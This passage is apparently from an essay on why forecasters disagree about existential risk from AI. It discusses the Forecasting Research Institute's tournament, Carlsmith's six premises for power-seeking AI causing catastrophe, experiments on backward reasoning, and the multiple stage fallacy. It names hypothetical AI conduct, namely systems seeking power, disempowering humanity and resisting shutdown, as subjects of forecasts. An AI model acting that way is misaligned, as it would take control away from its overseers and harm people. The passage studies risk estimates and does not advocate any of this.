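Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the disagreement about AI stems from more general differences in outlook. They report that the sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the observation that when more intelligent species arrived, they often wiped out less intelligent ones. A general outlook of this kind would be a shared cause of a person's beliefs about AI risk.

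One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary objected that the study had observed trust in multi-step arguments only on the subject of AI. The concerned participants might trust such arguments on most questions, as a general habit of thought, or they might make an exception for a conclusion they are attached to. Another reader suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, whatever kind of argument they prefer. On that view, the concerned group's opinions about AI explain its arguments, rather than the reverse.

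The participants' own statements make the contrast less clear. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Both groups doubted outcomes that require many steps. If catastrophe requires five steps with a 60% chance each, its probability is 0.6⁵, or 8%. If survival requires five such steps, the probability of catastrophe is 92%. The groups may have differed less in how much they trusted long arguments than in which outcome they thought required many steps.

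Evidence on other risks is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that estimates of AI, biological and nuclear risks were correlated in the 2022 tournament. This fits a general disposition, but pessimism and trust in theory would explain it equally well. However, the institute's chief executive says in *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that superforecasters and specialists have so far been relatively aligned on how AI affects biological and cybersecurity risks. If the two groups generally weighed arguments differently, they should have disagreed there too, unless judging those risks requires less theory.

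The worldview explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. To do that, researchers would have to measure trust in long arguments on unrelated subjects. The institute says it would like to find out whether the difference persists in other debates.

The institute's suggestions about personality are weaker. It noticed that sceptics spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails more readily, so they might be more conscientious. But it had recruited them from the earlier tournament partly for the quality of their written reasoning, which would favour diligent people whatever they thought about AI. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to experience. With 11 people in each group, a personality test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were very large, about 1.2 standard deviations or more.

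### Whether people update as they said they would

A conditional forecast is a prediction about one's own future beliefs, and the study contains signs that such predictions are unreliable. Participants twice estimated the chance of catastrophe if AI were to kill people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first. In the ten-minute version, the median concerned participant's estimate was 37%, above the group's usual 25%. In the hour-long version, it was 17%, so the same event now lowered the estimate instead of raising it.

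Concerned participants also often said that particular AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because politicians were paying more attention to AI. They may have been responding to a broader change than any one policy, but their conditional forecasts had given little indication that political attention would lower their estimates.

Part of the problem is that people imagine different events when given the same condition. A concerned participant asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down may picture a system defying governments, while a sceptic may picture a program that only technically meets the definition. Their conditional forecasts could then be very different even if they would react the same way to the same real event.

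The institute also did not ask for the chance of catastrophe if an event failed to happen. It calculated that figure from the other three answers:

P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] / [1 − P(C)]

Calculating the fourth number from the other three ensures that the parts always add up to the stated overall estimate, which removes the most useful check on a person's reasoning. Only extreme contradictions remain visible. For example, if someone's overall estimate is 20%, but they give the crux a 50% chance and estimate 50% if it happens, the formula gives −10% if it doesn't. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 forecasts, 2% of the total, as incoherent. Asking for all four numbers could have revealed smaller contradictions.

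A later report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored forecasts from the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. But accuracy on these questions doesn't show whether people revise their catastrophe estimates as they said they would.

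To test that, researchers could return to the same people after a crux resolves, perhaps through the institute's monthly expert panel. If testers don't find the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate should fall by 3.5 points, so a fall of 0.7 points would be a fifth of the change she predicted. Other news will also have influenced her by then, so the researchers should compare people who said the crux mattered a lot with people who, like Eve with cyberattacks, said it didn't matter at all. If forward inference produces the estimates, the first group should change more, as in a persuasion experiment, but if a disposition produces them, the earlier conditional forecasts should be of little use in predicting who changes.

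## Reasoning backwards from the catastrophe estimate to the premises

Ines could have chosen her conditional forecasts to fit the 40% she already believed, just as someone who supports a catastrophe estimate with a list of premises could have chosen the premises to fit the estimate. If she reasoned backwards, she may combine a short timeline with distrust of the off switch only because both support that number.

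### An argument in six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the case for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to superforecasters. Carlsmith published their combined answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

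| Premise | Carlsmith's report, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Building a version that won't seek power is much harder than building one that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
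| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's values give 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new values for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones had changed.

Someone committed to a 30% chance of catastrophe needs to give the six premises an average probability of about 0.82, because 0.82⁶ is about 0.30. Tom, at 0.5%, needs an average of about 0.41. Either average would seem reasonable as an answer to a single question about the future of technology, yet the two conclusions differ by a factor of 60. People can therefore defend very different estimates by adjusting all six premises a little, without giving any answer that seems absurd.

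If the probabilities someone gives for seven premises multiply to exactly 30%, and 30% is also her direct estimate of catastrophe, she may have calculated the estimate from the premises or chosen the premise probabilities to fit the estimate. The match doesn't show which she did, because she would write down the same seven numbers either way.

Carlsmith is open about adjusting his probabilities. His appendix restates the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. But he writes that he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions, so the second 5% does little to confirm the first. He also reports that his central estimate varies between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations are salient to him. To keep his premises consistent with that estimate when it changes, he would have to change some of their probabilities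 too.

The superforecasters' overall figure was 1%, though their median answers multiply to only 0.2% because separate medians don't combine exactly. Their first three answers were higher than Carlsmith's, with a product of 42% against his 21%, so they didn't mark down every premise to reach a low conclusion. Their last three have a product of 0.5%, against 25% for his.

This is evidence against the simplest kind of backward inference, in which a person's overall attitude affects every answer equally. But someone who wants to keep a low catastrophe estimate has to lower only one premise. A convenient one to lower is how far a future disaster would spread, since nobody can check the answer.

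### A libel case that students had never heard of

To tell whether reaching a conclusion changes how people judge its premises, researchers need to know what people thought of the premises beforehand. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, used a fictional lawsuit to do this. An investor called Smith posts a warning about the software company Quest on an internet message board. Quest's share price collapses, the company goes bankrupt, and it sues him for libel. The two sides disagree on six points, including whether the warning was well founded, what Smith's motive was, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

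Before they knew about the case, 54 students rated the arguments on a scale from −5 to 5, with each argument posed as a separate question about other companies and people. A few minutes later they read the case, gave a verdict and rated the arguments again. The main analysis covers 48 of the students, because the other six changed sides partway through.

| Verdict | Students | Average support for Quest's arguments before | After |
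|---|---|---|---|
| For Quest | 26 | 0.37 | 1.42 |
| For Smith | 22 | −0.20 | −1.56 |

Holyoak and Simon call such changes coherence shifts. At first, only two of the 21 correlations among the six points and the eventual verdict were significantly positive. Afterwards, 20 were. The change happened within an hour, among the same people answering much the same questions. A survey taken only at the end might have suggested that a lasting disposition explained people's views on all six points.

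Holyoak and Simon explain the shifts with a network in which support runs both ways along every link. An argument makes a verdict more attractive, and the favoured verdict then makes the other arguments for it look stronger and the opposing ones weaker, until the assessments stop changing.

Thirty of the students had to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and rated the arguments in the meantime. Their ratings had already shifted by then and changed little afterwards, so the students weren't only defending a verdict they had already given. However, they had just stated which side they leaned towards, and may have been defending that.

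Some students also reasoned forwards, from a premise to the verdict. Those who later found for Quest had favoured regulating the internet more from the start, at 1.96 compared with −1.09 for those who later found against it. They may have leaned towards Quest because of that one premise, then adjusted their views on the other points to fit.

In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon changed one premise. They randomly assigned 64 students to read that Smith had a history of either honest concern about companies or unscrupulous manipulation. Of the students who read about the unscrupulous Smith, 78% found for Quest, compared with 28% of those who read about the honest one. Average support for Quest on the five points other than motive was about equal in the two groups at first, but ended at 0.93 in the unscrupulous group and −0.71 in the honest group.

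Simon et al. (2004) later described this as a shift in all the other inferences, including some unrelated to the one the experimenters manipulated. The original results support that description less clearly. The groups differed significantly on whether the warning was true, whether it caused the collapse and whether Smith broke a company rule. Smith's record is a fair reason to revise one's opinion on at least the first and last of these. His record should be irrelevant to free speech and the newspaper analogy, and the differences there were in the expected direction but not significant (p = 0.28 and 0.12).

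Later work found similar shifts in other tasks, including analogies, social reasoning and factual inferences (Simon et al., 2008). In the experiments reported in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, people who changed their preferred decision also changed their view of the facts to match.

People's memories may also shift. In a small repeat of the experiment with 19 students, Holyoak and Simon asked them two weeks later to recall their original ratings. Those who had found for Smith remembered an average of −1.32, but their actual average had been −0.30. Those who had found for Quest remembered theirs almost exactly, and the difference between the groups was only suggestive (p = 0.07). Still, this result is a reason not to rely on Ines's own account of whether her timeline or her catastrophe estimate came first.

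### When a conclusion should change the premises

As the earlier example of a trusted panel showed, reasoning from a conclusion to its premises can be sound. With six premises, the calculation also shows how far each one should move. Suppose such a panel, again giving no reasons, persuades someone who holds Carlsmith's 2021 values to raise her estimate from 5.1% to 10%. If the catastrophe U happens in the way the argument describes, all six premises are true, including the first, A. Her old values imply a probability for A if the catastrophe doesn't happen:

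P(A|not U) = (0.65 − 0.051) / (1 − 0.051) = 0.63

Her new probability for A is then:

P(A) = 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.63 = 0.67

She repeats the calculation for each later premise, counting only the cases where the earlier ones hold, and gets 82%, 46%, 72%, 57% and 97%. The six new values multiply to 10%. Her backward reasoning is valid, provided that the panel's opinion is evidence about the premises only through what it implies about the catastrophe.

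The changes are very uneven. The fifth premise rises by 17 points and the first by only 2, because capable AI is quite likely to exist even if no catastrophe follows. Likewise, someone who started from Carlsmith's values and had good grounds for a conclusion of 1% should lower the fifth premise from 40% to 13%, but the first only from 65% to 63%. The superforecasters' very low answer on disempowerment could therefore come from a justified general scepticism about predictions of doom, but that wouldn't explain why their first three answers were higher than Carlsmith's.

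Carlsmith writes in *Superforecasting the premises* that the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, but that their numbers had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He reasoned that if higher numbers would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him less so.

The woman who moved to 10% because she trusted the panel can't then cite her increased confidence in the premises as further support for 10%, since that would count the same evidence twice. This mistake may be easy to make, because a set of beliefs that fit together feels convincing. Holyoak and Simon's students split almost evenly over who should win, yet three-quarters of them chose one of the two highest levels of confidence in their verdict.

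### Finding out which came first

One test is to randomise the order of the questions. Half of the participants estimate the chance of catastrophe and then the probabilities of the six premises, and the other half do the reverse. Suppose the premise probabilities multiply to a typical 4% among people who start with the premises and 8% among people who start with the conclusion. Stating the conclusion first would then have changed the premise estimates. If the standard deviation of the products is a factor of ten, detecting a doubling takes about 175 people per group.

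The same data would show forward inference if people's overall estimates came closer to the product when they had answered the premises first. But the test works best on people who make up their answers on the spot. Ines has her 40% in mind whichever question comes first, so the order may not affect her answers even if she chose all her answers on the premises to fit the 40%.

Researchers could instead ask about the premises before participants know what they are for, as in the libel case. In March, a survey about business software could ask how much companies would gain from programs that make and carry out their own plans. In June, all the participants would answer the question again, but a random half would see it as the second premise of the full argument. If worried people raised their answers and sceptics lowered theirs only in the half that saw the argument, the conclusion would be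 affecting the premise. This would be harder to do for the later premises, since a question about AI disempowering humanity is likely to reveal the subject.

The remaining test changes only the conclusion and checks whether participants then revise the premises, as in the two-way persuasion design. News of expert opinion works well here because it can leave out the experts' reasons. Participants may still guess those reasons, for instance that worried experts must expect AI soon, so researchers should tell everyone the experts' timelines beforehand. The researchers can then judge the result against the calculation above. If a participant with Carlsmith's values raised their catastrophe estimate to 10%, raising the first premise by 2 points would be reasonable, but raising it by 15 points would be far more than the news justified.

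The AI risk studies closest to these tests each lack an essential part. Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether multiplying the probabilities they gave the premises produced a different answer from estimating the catastrophe directly, but it put the question in the survey's final section instead of randomising its position. AI Impacts' argument from expert opinion addressed only the conclusion, but the study didn't measure beliefs about any premise. So the evidence that people reason backwards comes from lawsuits, and applying it to AI risk is still a guess, though a plausible one.

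### The number of premises

A conclusion can also influence how many premises an argument has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objects to splitting a claim into stages and multiplying their probabilities. His main example, in the wiki entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but the probability on prediction markets was 75%.

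Yudkowsky sees three problems with estimating an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of many stages. People don't revise the probability of a later stage enough when they assume the earlier ones have happened. They forget that the outcome can come about in other ways. They also prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages lowers the product whatever the subject. If a reader gives every stage 70%, the product is 34% for three stages, 12% for six and 3% for ten. He adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, which would be reasoning backwards from the conclusion to the structure of the argument.

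Yudkowsky had criticised jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) accepts that the method can mislead but defends it as a good way to make predictions. He says that his probabilities were conditional, and that he chose the threshold for signing up before he built the model. Choosing the threshold first is a sensible precaution against adjusting the numbers to suit a decision. He adds that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying together the shares of customers who complete each step, with fairly good results.

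Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false, and would add a percentage point or two for this. But he also argues that an argument with few premises, or a direct guess, can hide how many things have to happen. He makes this point again in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that listing alternatives can also distort an estimate. Someone who imagines ten independent routes to disaster and gives each only a 10% chance ends up with a 65% chance of disaster.

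Given this objection, researchers could run another test, randomly giving people either the three-premise or the six-premise version of Carlsmith's argument. To reach an estimate of 30%, a person would have to give the premises an average probability of 0.67 in the three-premise version and 0.82 in the six-premise version. If the product of the probabilities were much lower in the six-premise group, most people could not be choosing their answers to reach a fixed conclusion. If the product were the same in both groups, the result would be harder to interpret, because people who reasoned carefully from the premises to the estimate would also produce it.

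### Reasons given on a podcast

*Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, examines what people say when they argue freely, in episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. It uses language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises speakers offered for them. When speakers disagreed about existential risk, about two-thirds of the basic disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace.

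The study is useful for seeing which reasons people cite but, as it acknowledges, it doesn't show how they reached their conclusions. Pessimistic conclusions came with more premises than optimistic ones (5.85 against 5.47 on average), and the study suggests that pessimists may have felt they had to argue at greater length.

The method can also make speakers look more consistent than they are. For 76% of the conclusions, the models supplied at least one premise the speaker had left unstated, on the assumption that the argument was meant to be coherent. Yampolskiy, for instance, argued that permanently safe AI would be like software that stays free of bugs for a century, and the models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. He probably believes that, but it is in the data because his argument would be incomplete without it. A study that fills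 gaps this way can't also test whether people's premises lead to their conclusions.

The recordings could still provide some evidence about whether the premise or the conclusion came first, because some guests appeared more than once. Suppose a guest said in 2019 that AI was safe because it couldn't write working programs, and in 2025 that it was safe because companies would test it carefully. He would have kept his conclusion after his original premise failed. One such guest might have found a better reason, but if most returning guests replaced their failed premises and few changed their conclusions, backward inference would be a likely explanation.
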